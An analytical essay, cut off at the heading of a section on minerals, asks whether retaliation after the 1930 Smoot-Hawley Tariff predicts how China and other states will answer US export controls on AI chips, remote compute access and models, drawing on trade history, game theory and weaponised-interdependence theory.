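# Do the Reprisals After the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Predict How Rival States Will Answer US Limits on AI Chips and Models?

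## The 1930 tariff, the AI restrictions and what a prediction would mean

The Tariff Act of 1930, usually called the Smoot-Hawley Tariff after the senator and the congressman who steered it through Congress, raised US taxes on several hundred kinds of imported goods. Several trading partners then raised their own taxes on American goods, and the episode has been the standard example of a trade measure that provokes retaliation ever since. The economist Anthony O'Brien recounts that Vice President Al Gore gave Ross Perot a framed portrait of Smoot and Hawley during their televised debate on the North American Free Trade Agreement in the 1990s, assuming viewers would understand the reference.

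Whether the episode also predicts how China and other states will answer American limits on AI is an open question. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. The next day China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. The rule took effect on 19 November. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day but left their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). An official in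 Washington who takes 1930 as a guide would now expect similar retaliation, probably from several countries, while one who thinks the old case irrelevant might expect a quite different response, or very little.

### Tariffs and export controls

A tariff is a tax on imports, which makes foreign goods more expensive at home but does not forbid them. The effect on price can be smaller than one would expect from the headline rate. In *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932*, the trade historian Douglas Irwin (2017) calculates that an import worth one dollar before tax sold for about $1.40 under the old average rate and $1.46 under the new one, set by the 1930 Act, a rise of roughly 4 per cent for the buyer.

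An export control forbids a country's own firms to sell certain goods, technology or services abroad, or makes them apply for a licence first. If the government refuses the licence, the foreign buyer cannot get the item by paying slightly more. A tariff hurts foreign sellers, while an export control hurts foreign buyers and the exporters of the country that imposes it.

In 1930, many of America's trading partners had a most-favoured-nation obligation to it, meaning a treaty duty to charge it no higher tariff than any other country paid. These governments could not tax American cars more heavily than British ones, but they could raise the tariff on all cars, knowing that most of them were American. Irwin thinks such treaties often held the larger European states back from open reprisals. Export controls do not require equal treatment, because the purpose of a licence is to treat one customer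 differently from another.

### How the Act came about and what it did

The Act began as an attempt to help farmers. They had borrowed heavily during the First World War, when fighting cut European harvests, and prices collapsed in 1920 and 1921 as European production recovered. Farm incomes stayed low for the rest of the decade. President Coolidge twice vetoed price supports, so in the 1928 election campaign Herbert Hoover and the Republicans offered higher tariffs on farm goods instead. This was a poor remedy because the United States sold half of its cotton, a third of its tobacco and a fifth of its wheat abroad, and a tax on imports does little for a grower who exports. Manufacturers had not been asking for more protection. In Irwin's account, politicians offered the tariff before any interest group demanded it.

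Willis Hawley's committee in the House of Representatives heard 1,100 people in early 1929, nearly all small or medium-sized producers who wanted to keep or raise the duties on their products. The House bill raised 845 rates and cut 82, and it favoured factory goods as much as farm goods. In the Senate, a coalition of Democrats and Midwestern Republicans spent the winter cutting the industrial rates back. Then, in March 1930, senators began trading votes on unrelated products and reversed many of those cuts. In the clearest case, the Senate voted for a sugar duty of $2.50 per hundredweight less than two months after voting to restore the 1922 rate of $1.75.

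The final version of the bill passed the Senate on 13 June by 44 votes to 42. Five Democrats made the difference, won over by duties on commodities from their states: sugar in Louisiana, wool in Wyoming and fruit in Florida. More than a thousand economists had urged Hoover to veto the bill, but he signed it on 17 June 1930 and it took effect the next day.

Of 3,295 taxable items, the Act raised the duty on 890, lowered it on 235 and left 2,170 unchanged. The US Tariff Commission calculated the effect on the average rate for dutiable imports (those subject to a tariff) by applying the old and new duties to the goods imported in 1928. Irwin reports a rise from 35.65 to 41.14 per cent, which he rounds to six percentage points. O'Brien, also citing the Tariff Commission, gives the same final rate but a starting rate of 38.48 per cent, a rise of only about two and a half points. Later quantitative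 work has used Irwin's figure. By either figure, the increase was smaller than that of the 1922 tariff, which had added more than thirteen points.

The average tariff nonetheless reached 59 per cent by 1932. Most duties were fixed sums per pound or per ton, so they became a larger share of the goods' value as prices fell, and Irwin attributes only about a third of the total rise since 1929 to the Act. Foreign exporters in 1932 therefore faced much higher effective tariffs than Congress had voted for, which makes it harder to say exactly what foreign governments were angry about.

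### Three kinds of AI restriction

American limits on AI have three targets, and the oldest is the sale of chips. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, opens with the example of the October 2022 export controls. Through these, the United States tried to cut China off from leading-edge semiconductors, which companies use to train and run AI models.

A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent time on them in a data centre in another country. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricts this remote access. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries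 under a US arms embargo. The bureau describes this as an extension of the existing licence requirement for chip sales.

Model access is the ability to use an AI model, either through a company's online service or by holding a copy of the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, set worldwide controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. Limits on model access therefore have a thinner official record than the other kinds of restriction.

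### What counts as retaliation

Economic historians use the term "trade war" more narrowly than people do in casual talk, where it tends to cover any period in which several countries raise barriers. Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke (2021), in *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War*, take their definition from a 1987 book by the political scientist John Conybeare. He defines a trade war as an intense conflict in which states bargain and retaliate mainly over economic objectives connected with their traded goods and services, by using "restrictions on the free flow of goods or services".

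The AI restrictions fit the part about means, but whether they fit the part about objectives is disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its rule by the military and intelligence uses of advanced models, while Beijing says that Washington has stretched the idea of national security too far. This dispute can stay unsettled here because retaliation depends on the motive for the reply, not the motive for the first measure. Retaliation is a measure that a state takes mainly because of another state's measure, and not for domestic reasons. Protests and threats do not count. Retaliation in kind applies the same sort of measure to the same sort of trade, such as a tariff for a tariff. A ban on selling minerals in answer to a ban on selling chips is retaliation, but not in kind.

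Mitchener and colleagues also set out three responses to the 1930 Act that Irwin had distinguished in an earlier article:

- A state could take direct measures against the United States.
- It could read the Act as a sign that international discipline over trade policy had broken down, and put up barriers against everybody.
- It could make no response to the Act at all. In the middle of the Depression such a state might still raise its tariffs, for reasons of its own.

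Only direct reprisals are retaliation in the strict sense. Irwin guessed that they were the least common of the three, and that most countries were not really responding to the United States.

All three can look alike in a tariff schedule. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger remarked that it can be "difficult to disengage reason from excuse". Suppose a country keeps its most-favoured-nation promises and raises the duty on cars from everywhere. This is a reprisal if it chose cars because Americans sell them, and ordinary protection if it wanted to shelter its own car makers anyway. The American exporter loses the same sale either way. Reed Smoot had an obvious interest in calling such duties ordinary protection, and he was partly right when he argued in 1931 that every country had acted for its own economic reasons.

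The same doubt applies to AI. A government that spends heavily on domestic chips after losing access to American ones may be responding to the loss, or it may be carrying out a plan it already had. To tell which, it helps to know when the measure was adopted, whether it singles out the United States, what officials said when they adopted it, and whether they offered to drop it if Washington dropped its restrictions.

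### The 1930 model

The popular lesson of Smoot-Hawley combines several claims, which together make up the 1930 model. Few scholars would accept all of them, but each has some basis in the historical record and can be tested separately.

1. Harmed states reply. A state whose trade suffers takes some measure against the initiator that it would not otherwise have taken.
2. They reply in kind. In 1930 that meant a tariff for a tariff. The counterpart for an American chip control would be a limit on selling chips, computing power or models to Americans.
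3. They aim at what the initiator sells most. Mitchener and colleagues argue that countries bound by most-favoured-nation treaties got round them this way, by choosing goods such as cars. For AI the thing to look for is whether replies fall on the big American sales in the replying country, or instead on things that Americans need to buy.
4. Many states join in. For the AI restrictions this has to include states other than China, since a quarrel between two governments is not what people have in mind when they invoke 1930.
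5. Each reply draws another, so barriers ratchet up. Here the test is whether the initiator answers the answer, and whether barriers come down again afterwards.

Much of this account comes from contemporaries. In May 1930 the protesting economists warned that the bill would "invite other nations to compete with us in raising further barriers to trade". Two years later the League of Nations, the interwar forerunner of the United Nations, described the tariff as the signal for a burst of tariff-making abroad and named six countries that had raised duties almost at once. Its report called the burst "partly at least" a matter of reprisals, a qualification that the popular version mostly omits.

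Irwin's second response is a particular problem for testing the last two claims. If governments conclude that the old restraint has gone and protect themselves against all other countries, barriers rise in one country after another without anyone retaliating. A count of new barriers would then seem to confirm the model even though its mechanism was absent. There is also a serious argument that the ratchet should be weak for chips. Bradford and colleagues contend that domestic politics and commercial interests in the United States, China and the European Union restrain escalation, so that periods of easing follow periods of tightening.

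### What one case can and cannot establish

A single episode can refute a claim that something never happens. Republican leaders in 1930 dismissed Democratic warnings of foreign reprisals as hypothetical, and Canada's reply alone proved them wrong. One case can also reveal a method that would be hard to guess from theory. For example, governments whose treaties forbade them to single out the United States targeted cars.

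The 1930 tariff alone cannot show how likely retaliation is. The United States also raised its tariffs in 1890 and, by much more, in 1922. An estimate of how often foreign governments retaliate would have to include the responses to those increases, which the popular lesson leaves out. The 1930 case is a poor basis for a forecast because people single it out for how badly the following years went.

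The sequence of events does not establish cause either. As O'Brien points out, American exports would have fallen after 1930 anyway, because incomes were falling in Canada, Britain and elsewhere, and because some countries raised tariffs for unrelated reasons. Economic historians can partly solve this problem because dozens of countries faced the same Act. Mitchener and colleagues assembled quarterly trade figures for 99 economies and compared those that protested or retaliated with those that did neither, which is much better than reasoning from the totals. But every country in the comparison was reacting to a tariff, and in the same slump, so even careful statistics cannot show how the same governments would have reacted to a refusal to sell.

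Applying the 1930 case to AI requires a judgement about which of its features caused the reprisals. The 1930 Act taxed goods from all over the world to help American producers, whereas the AI rules deny supplies to particular countries. Congress also worked on the tariff in public for eighteen months, which gave foreign governments time to protest before it affected their trade. By contrast, the Commerce Department filed its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and the rule took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foreign governments that want to change such a rule must try after it has been issued, when a threat and a reprisal are closer together.

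Any of the five claims could also be false while others are true. For example, China might answer every American restriction but never in kind, which would support the first claim and refute the second. The AI record is also short, and China has been the main target throughout, so the record can more easily discredit a claim about how states in general behave than establish one.

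## The view that restrictions set off a spiral of retaliation

Several people who study chip controls describe something close to the 1930 model of retaliation, but none appears to have compared the AI restrictions with the Smoot-Hawley Tariff in detail. Writers who mention 1930 are generally discussing tariffs. Wilse-Samson's *Trade Controls*, for example, calls the exchange that followed the American tariffs on China in 2018 the largest trade war between major economies since Smoot-Hawley.

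Writers on the chip controls have also used other precedents. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with CoCom, the body through which the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. That comparison offers lessons about leaks and quarrels among allies, but hardly any about reprisals by the target. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* compares them with the export controls that the United States placed on Japan from 1940, which gave Japan a motive to strike before it lost the means of waging war.

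Anyone making the case for a 1930-style spiral over AI therefore has to assemble it from analysts' writing on chips and the economic theory of tariff wars.

### How analysts describe the exchange over chips

Much of the published argument starts from the similarity between Chinese and American export controls. In *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, four researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, note that China modelled its 2020 Export Control Law heavily on the American system, including its lists of controlled items and restricted companies. China also claims authority over foreign firms that re-export Chinese goods. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, only the United States had done that before, and Beijing had criticised it strongly. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, describes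 the system Beijing is now building as a "mirror image" of the American controls. Xue Gong, a scholar in Singapore, notes in RSIS's *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026) that Article 48 of the Chinese law authorises "reciprocal measures" against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security and interests.

The argument also needs evidence that American measures prompted the Chinese ones, because China could copy American rules without retaliating. Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, look at four episodes between August 2020 and February 2025 and conclude that China's controls developed largely in direct response to American ones, often following within days. A writer for Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, makes a similar point about the origin of China's controls, noting that Beijing enacted its export control law two months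 after Washington tightened restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei in August 2020.

The timing of the four episodes suggests retaliation, but they cannot show how often Beijing did not respond to an American measure. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China specialists, traces the first tools of the Chinese system to the late 1990s. It agrees that China built the present framework mainly for deterrence and coercion, in response to what Beijing saw as American weaponisation of trade, but adds that the framework also serves industrial policy.

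CSIS describes 2025 as an "escalatory spiral." In the spring, American tariffs led China to limit exports of rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), and Washington then restricted chip-design software and ethane. A truce followed in June. In the autumn, an American rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms and sweeping Chinese controls on rare earths came within two weeks of each other, and both sides soon suspended them. These exchanges are good evidence that the country that acts first sometimes responds to retaliation, but weaker evidence that restrictions keep escalating, because both rounds ended in a truce and the spring round began with a tariff, not a limit on AI.

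Critics of chip controls make an argument closer to the popular reading of 1930. In December 2024 the United States restricted 24 more types of chipmaking tool, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. *China Goes Tit for Tat Over U.S. Chip Bans*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, does not mention Smoot or Hawley, but its subheading describes semiconductor protectionism in similar terms, as "a downward spiral that makes both parties poorer".

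"Protectionism" is an odd word for American chip controls, which stop American firms from selling and mostly shelter Chinese industry. Triolo, who also opposes the present controls, describes Chinese toolmakers that grew quickly once customers lost access to American equipment and that now compete with American firms abroad. This objection does not defeat the argument, however, because a spiral requires only a harmful measure and a harmful reply.

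### One round of the tariff game

Economists usually explain tariff wars with a game for two countries. Each decides whether to keep its market open or raise its tariff, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose these numbers stand for each country's welfare over a year:

| | B stays open | B raises its tariff |
|---|---|---|
| A stays open | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| A raises its tariff | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

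A can reach 12 even though its tariff raises import prices for its own shoppers. When a large country taxes an import, it buys less of it, and foreign sellers cut their prices to keep sales. If the tariff is not too high, the cheaper supply and the tax revenue together outweigh the shoppers' loss. The textbook chapter *Retaliation and Trade Wars* sets out the standard result that the foreign country loses more than the first one gains, which is why B loses 4 when A gains 2.

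If country B stays open, country A gets 12 by raising its tariff and 10 by leaving it alone. If B raises its tariff, A gets 8 by raising and 6 by staying open. A does better by raising its tariff whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore raise their tariffs and get 8 each, although each would have got 10 if both had stayed open. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither country retaliates in this version, because B would have raised its tariff whatever A did. This resembles a response to the 1930 Act that Irwin thought was common, in which governments put up barriers for reasons of their own. One country's reply can depend on what the other did only if they meet again.

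### Why openness can last

If governments set tariffs only once, tariffs would be high everywhere. *Falling Dominoes?* (Bonadio, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2026) cites estimates that a country acting purely in its own interest would choose tariffs of 20 to 60 per cent, whereas actual rates between most pairs of countries are often as low as 3 or 4 per cent. The usual explanation is that governments set tariffs repeatedly, and if one raises its tariffs today, others will retaliate later.

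Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to next year's welfare compared with this year's. Suppose both countries understand that a single breach ends openness for good. A country that keeps its market open gets 10 every year, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. A country that raises its tariff gets 12 this year and 8 in every later year, worth 12 + 8δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ), openness is at least as good when

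10 ≥ 12(1 − δ) + 8δ, or 10 ≥ 12 − 4δ.

Openness lasts when δ, the weight a government puts on future payoffs, is at least one half. With a δ of 0.9, openness is worth 100 and a breach 84. With a δ of 0.3, openness is worth about 14.3 and a breach about 15.4, so the impatient government breaches.

δ depends partly on how long a state gains from a breach before its rival responds. If China responds within days, as Luck and Gray report, the gain is brief and the future weighs almost as much as the present. With these numbers, openness should then be easy to keep. Mei (2020), in *Sustainable Cooperation in International Trade*, reaches a similar result with trade data for nine large economies and the rest of the world. Each could gain between 1.1 and 4.5 per cent in real spending by raising its tariffs while the others left theirs unchanged, but it would need very little patience to refrain if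 the alternative were a full tariff war.

The same theory that explains tariff wars also explains why trade mostly stays open. A spiral can begin only if something is already wrong with the trading arrangement, and the modelling gives some indication of what that might be.

One possibility is that the punishment is too weak. When Mei assumes that other countries may raise tariffs only as far as their World Trade Organization (WTO) ceilings, every country would need a patience level above one, which no government can have. *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments* (Lockwood and Zissimos, 2002) shows that full free trade cannot survive if a reply may not exceed the original breach. Strictly proportionate retaliation, which WTO rules allow, may deter too little.

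Mei finds that if only the country hit by a tariff increase retaliates, the existing low tariffs can't be sustained, because countries can then target their weakest trading partners. This finding is relevant to AI restrictions because they fall mainly on one country. A government deciding whether to limit chip sales to China has little reason to expect Europe or Japan to retaliate on China's behalf.

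The theory gives less support to the fourth claim of the 1930 model, that many states join in. Bonadio and colleagues simulate an American withdrawal from world trade, using the European Union, China and 40 other countries, and find that it barely changes the remaining countries' incentives to keep tariffs low with one another. The simulated governments calculate welfare in steady conditions. A cabinet facing bank failures in 1931 might have behaved quite differently, so the result cannot rule out tariffs spreading in a slump. It does suggest that the spread would need a cause beyond the first country's departure.

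### Tit-for-tat and the echo

Ending openness for good after one breach is a harsh rule that few governments, if any, seem to follow. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made a more realistic rule famous. In 1980, he invited researchers from several fields to submit computer programs for a tournament, according to *The Shadow of Tomorrow*, an online course unit from ClassBuild. Each program played a 200-round prisoner's dilemma against every other program for points.

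The winner was one of the simplest entries, tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won a second, larger tournament, even though the entrants knew the results of the first. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single match. It won by scoring well with many different partners, because it punished a breach at once and resumed cooperating as soon as the other side did.

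Tit-for-tat also deters as well as the harsher rule, at least with the payoffs in the table. A country that raises its tariff once against a tit-for-tat player and then reopens gets 12 in the first year and 6 in the second, instead of 10 in each. Gaining 2 now and losing 4 next year is worthwhile only if δ is below one half.

The weakness of the rule is that it copies mistakes. Imagine that A and B both play tit-for-tat and that B misreads a harmless change in A's customs procedures as a new tariff:

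1. In the next round B raises its tariff in reply, while A, which saw B cooperate, stays open.
2. A then copies B's tariff, and B, which saw A stay open, goes back to cooperating.
3. B copies A's tariff, A reopens, and so on without end.

Each country now alternates between 12 and 6, an average of 9, and each can truthfully say that it is only responding. A second misreading can happen to end the echo, or it can leave both countries stuck at 8 each. The echo would fade if each reply were slightly smaller than the measure before it. But this is in tension with Lockwood and Zissimos's result, because a reply mild enough to stop an echo may be too mild to prevent a deliberate breach.

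Export controls are easier to misread than tariffs because a tariff is a published rate, while outsiders cannot see how licensing decisions are made. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56 per cent reported licence reviews that averaged more than 180 days. A Chinese buyer who waits that long cannot be sure whether the delay is due to a backlog or a deliberate policy.

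The two governments' supporters also disagree about who moved first. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, a newsletter's account of the views of Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, reports that many people in Washington regarded China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 as "disproportionate escalation". Cui's own account begins with the American expansion of controls on 29 September. An echo of retaliation, in which each side sees its own move as a response to the other's, would produce this kind of disagreement. But the disagreement does not prove there was an echo, because the September rule did widen the controls and Beijing could object to it without misreading anything.

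### Harry Johnson's large country

In the 1950s, the Canadian economist Harry Johnson asked what happens when the players are not equals, as they have been so far. In *Optimum Tariffs and Retaliation*, he complained that economists often overlooked the possibility that a country might gain from a tariff even after others retaliated.

He had the countries take turns, each choosing the best tariff for itself given the other's latest one. *General Equilibrium and Welfare in International Trade* (Chipman, 2012) works through an example with two identical countries. Each produces twice as much of the good it exports as of the good it imports, and people in both spend half their income on each good. Starting from free trade, the first country does best with a tariff of 58 per cent. The second replies with 36 per cent. The first then cuts its tariff to 43 per cent, the second raises its tariff to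 41 per cent, and they settle at 41.4 per cent.

Both countries lose from this tariff war. Trade falls by about half, and welfare drops from 2.25 to 2.18 on an index that would be 2 with no trade. But the tariffs hardly spiral upward. The reply is smaller than the original tariff, the first country lowers its tariff in its second move, and the process is practically over after four rounds. Chipman remarks that this contradicts the intuition that a worse attack deserves a heavier reply. Johnson showed that under other conditions the tariffs might cycle endlessly, which is closer to what people mean by a spiral, though barriers still fall during parts of each cycle.

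When countries are unequal, one of them can end a tariff war better off than under free trade. Kennan and Riezman (1988), in *Do Big Countries Win Tariff Wars?*, find that a country wins if it is substantially bigger than the other. Syropoulos (2002), in *Optimum Tariffs and Retaliation Revisited*, summarises Johnson's condition for winning as sufficiently large relative market power in world trade. Size is only a rough guide to that power. Kilolo (2018), in *Do big countries always win a tariff war?*, finds that the outcome also depends on what each country needs to consume.

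Suppose A is much larger than B, so that A gets 11 and B gets 5 when both raise their tariffs, while B gets only 4 if it leaves A's tariff unanswered. In the repeated game, A now prefers openness only if 10 ≥ 12(1 − δ) + 11δ, or 10 ≥ 12 − δ. That would require a δ of at least 2, but δ cannot exceed 1. However patient A is, it will not prefer openness, because the threatened punishment leaves it better off than openness does.

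The spiral view is still right that B will retaliate, since 5 is better than 4. But this result contradicts its warning that A will regret having started, so A is not under pressure to negotiate its way back. In 2018 Peter Navarro, then a White House trade adviser, predicted that no country would retaliate against American tariffs because the United States was the most lucrative market in the world. Mitchener and colleagues, writing on VoxEU, quote him and contradict him with the evidence from 1930. Johnson's theory contradicts him as well, since a big market may help a country win a tariff war but does not stop the other side from retaliating.

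Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Making America Great Again?*, modelled the tariffs of April 2025 with data from 194 countries. They found modest American gains if nobody retaliated and the revenue was used to cut income tax, and net losses if trading partners retaliated equally. So the United States does not seem large enough to be Johnson's winner against the whole world. This is weak evidence about a contest over chips, in which the opponent is mostly China and the weapon is not a tariff.

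### What has to be true of AI restrictions

This reasoning carries over from tariffs to chips, computing power and models only if both sides have a similar weapon, both lose when it is used, and each sees an economic motive in the other's actions.

The tariff game gives each country the same weapon, but Gong's RSIS commentary describes the American regime as built around denying technology to "adversaries that cannot retaliate in kind". China has no advanced chips to withhold from Americans, so a strict reading of the game would leave it stuck at 6 with no second move. Those who expect a spiral can answer that the weapons only need to do about equal harm. China refines about 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, according to figures Gong cites from the International Energy Agency. Luck and Gray also point to antimony, gallium and germanium for chips, and transformers for data centres.

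This preserves the forecast that a rival will retaliate but gives up the forecast that it will do so in kind. A government can raise a tariff as often as it likes, but a chokepoint, meaning a supply that others cannot soon replace, works less well after each use because buyers start looking elsewhere. Gong thinks Beijing will therefore target selected companies rather than impose blanket bans. Restrictions on American chips also lose force with each use, so many rounds of escalation seem unlikely on either side.

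There is fairly good evidence that both sides lose money. More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey said they had lost business to licensing delays, and 42 per cent had more than $10 million of exports held up. The source of the initiator's gain is less clear. A tariff raises revenue and pushes down foreign prices, but refusing a licence does neither, so the 12 in the table must represent something else, presumably the advantage of a weaker rival.

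Openness is harder to sustain once officials value that advantage for itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that robust enforcement of controls on chips and remote access would widen the American lead in computing power over Chinese firms from six times to twelve times in 2027. Suppose a government cares only about the difference between its own score and its rival's. Mutual openness then gives it 0 (10 minus 10), mutual restriction also gives it 0 (8 minus 8), and restricting alone gives it 6. Restricting first brings a gain in that round, and the permanent mutual restriction that follows is no worse than openness, so openness cannot last at any δ below 1. No real government cares only about that difference. Rhodium Group's analysts expect worry about Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to tighter controls,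 which implies that some people there still care about the losses.

The two governments disagree most openly on the assumption about motive. The CSIS researchers say that Beijing saw the 2022 controls as coercion meant to hobble China's technological rise, despite what Washington said about weapons. States routinely refuse to sell fighter jets to their rivals and seldom face trade reprisals for it. If Beijing put advanced chips in the same class, which it does not, it might protest and build its own without treating the refusal as a move in a trade war.

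American conduct in 2025 made Beijing's interpretation easier to believe. Washington limited exports of ethane, a feedstock for plastics with no clear connection to national security, and agreed in June to lift its new controls in return for rare-earth licences. Until then, the researchers argue, American officials had not used export controls as bargaining chips. If a government knows that its rival will trade controls away, it has a reason to retaliate so that it has something to offer in exchange.

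The motive could also shift back. Many who favour the tightest limits on AI now argue that the United States has only a short period to use its lead in computing power before AI systems can build their successors without human help. An administration that believed this would have little interest in easing its restrictions in exchange for minerals. Chinese reprisals would then win no concessions, however much they hurt, and the remaining reasons to expect them would be anger, domestic politics or the hope of deterring the next measure.

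## The view that a country cut off from AI technology answers by other means

Several writers on chip controls expect China to respond to American limits by restricting mineral exports, taking regulatory action, and relying on smuggled chips and its own factories, rather than by imposing the same limits in return. If they are right, the reprisals after Smoot-Hawley are a poor guide to the form of China's response, and they may also be a poor guide to how the dispute ends.

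### Why a chip ban has no mirror image

Any country that imports from the initiator of a tariff can respond with a tariff of its own, and its producers will usually welcome the protection from competition. An export control is harder to copy because it withholds something the rival needs, and the rival can respond in kind only by withholding something similar that the initiator needs.

China cannot answer in kind by withholding advanced AI chips, because the United States does not buy them from China. China is probably five to ten years from making the design software and the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuits on silicon) that would free it from American technology, according to assessments cited in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026). Withholding rented computing power would not work either, because the leading American AI companies do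 not depend on Chinese data centres.

China is a partial exception, because it makes many of the older chips used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment, and it packages and tests a large share of the world's chips. Cutting off those supplies would come closest to retaliation in kind, but carmakers and factories would bear the loss, while American AI companies went on training models much as before.

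Beijing could also refuse to buy American chips, though this costs the seller money only if Washington allows the sale. In late 2025 Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best, and Beijing signalled that it would restrict purchases, as Camba (2026) recounts in *The Burn and the Choke*. This is an unusual reprisal, because Americans who want the tightest controls would also like China to go without the chips.

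### Interdependence as a weapon

Much of the theory behind this view comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which describes the world economy as a set of networks. Banks, companies or computers are the nodes, and the ties between them carry money, data or goods. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. A widely used payment system, for example, is cheaper and more useful than one with few users. Over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and those hubs are mainly in the United States and other rich countries.

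Companies built the hubs for profit, but governments with authority over them can use them in two ways. They can read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut a rival off, which is the chokepoint effect. Weaponised interdependence means using these powers to coerce other states.

A government also needs laws and agencies that allow it to use a hub this way. Farrell and Newman studied SWIFT, the company through which banks send each other payment messages, and found that the United States and its allies could monitor the messages and cut users off. The United States could also monitor internet traffic, but it had no legal means of making its companies shut other countries out.

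The United States holds a central position in the chip supply chain and has the legal power to use it. Almost every modern chip depends at some stage on American design software or tools, and the foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with them. A factory in Taiwan may therefore have to turn away a Chinese customer even though no American is party to the sale. Tariffs don't reach this far. In 1930 Congress could tax Canadian goods entering the United States, but it could not stop Canada from selling them to Britain.

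China's control of rare earths is simpler. Several countries mine the ore, but Chinese plants process most of it, so China can restrict supply to the rest of the world just by requiring export licences.

Farrell and Newman expect states that suffer this treatment, or fear it, to isolate themselves from the network, turn it against the stronger state, or try to rebuild it so that they depend on it less. In 2018 Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers, and Farrell and Newman think this led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They acknowledge that their argument cannot predict exactly which strategy a rival will choose. But they expect that the more a state exploits its hubs, the more others will work to do without them. Its leverage would then decline over years, much more slowly than we would expect from the 1930 model.

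### The replies that remain

The quickest reply is to restrict exports that other countries depend on. Gallium goes into radio-frequency chips and power electronics, and rare earths go into the magnets of motors and weapons. A government can require a licence for each shipment, then grant, delay or refuse it depending on the buyer and how talks are going, without banning the exports outright. Natalucci and Rebucci note that such controls cannot directly affect the companies at the core of the American lead in technology. The controls work by hurting a wide range of other manufacturers, who can then press Washington to settle.

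Blocking mineral exports also hurts the country that does it. Camba argues that in practice an export ban raises mineral prices at home instead of lowering them, because traders hoard stock and processors delay sales. The Chinese price of one magnet material rose by about 40 per cent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. Foreign buyers also adapt. After a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and the Japanese government paid for mines and plants elsewhere. The carmakers Hyundai and Kia now hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid models.

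Refusing to buy from the country that imposed the limits is the response closest to the reprisals of 1930, because it shuts out that country's exports. China accounts for between a third and a half of world demand for semiconductors, so American chip designers could lose a lot of sales. Governments often use this method more cautiously, against companies with few sales at stake. In June 2026, China barred its agencies from buying from 46 American companies, including subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin and other arms makers. A news summary in China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) called the measures largely symbolic.

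A country can also retaliate through its regulators, who can open a security review of a company's products or withhold approval for a merger that needs consent in several countries. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) lists a national security review of imported printers and copiers among the countermeasures. An investigation starts to worry investors and customers on the day it opens, before any ruling. The government can also let it lapse quietly, which makes it useful in a negotiation.

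Substitution means that a country replaces technology it can no longer get with home-made or third-country supply. It takes years, and the two sides can't cancel it at a summit as they can a tariff or a licence rule. In 2025 Washington restricted chip-design software for a few weeks, and CSIS reports that Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies and continued the effort after the restriction ended. The wider controls also pushed Chinese companies and institutes that had been less committed to self-reliance to commit to it. Bradford and colleagues expect China to keep favouring state-led investment, while Washington relies on export controls that the president can order, so substitution suits the Chinese system. It is doubtful that substitution counts as retaliation, because Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. It harms the United States mainly by taking away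 future customers.

A country that can evade part of a restriction loses less from it and has less reason to retaliate. Camba cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers probably brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The 140,000 would make up 6 to 10 per cent of China's AI computing capacity. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites research in which American officials say that a buyer can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may take years to uncover it.

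Evasion can also lead a country to raise barriers without any reprisal. Before the remote-access rule, Chinese companies could lawfully rent time on Nvidia's top processors in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. Washington was responding to this gap in its own controls, so the new rule is not evidence of a retaliatory spiral.

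### The minerals game

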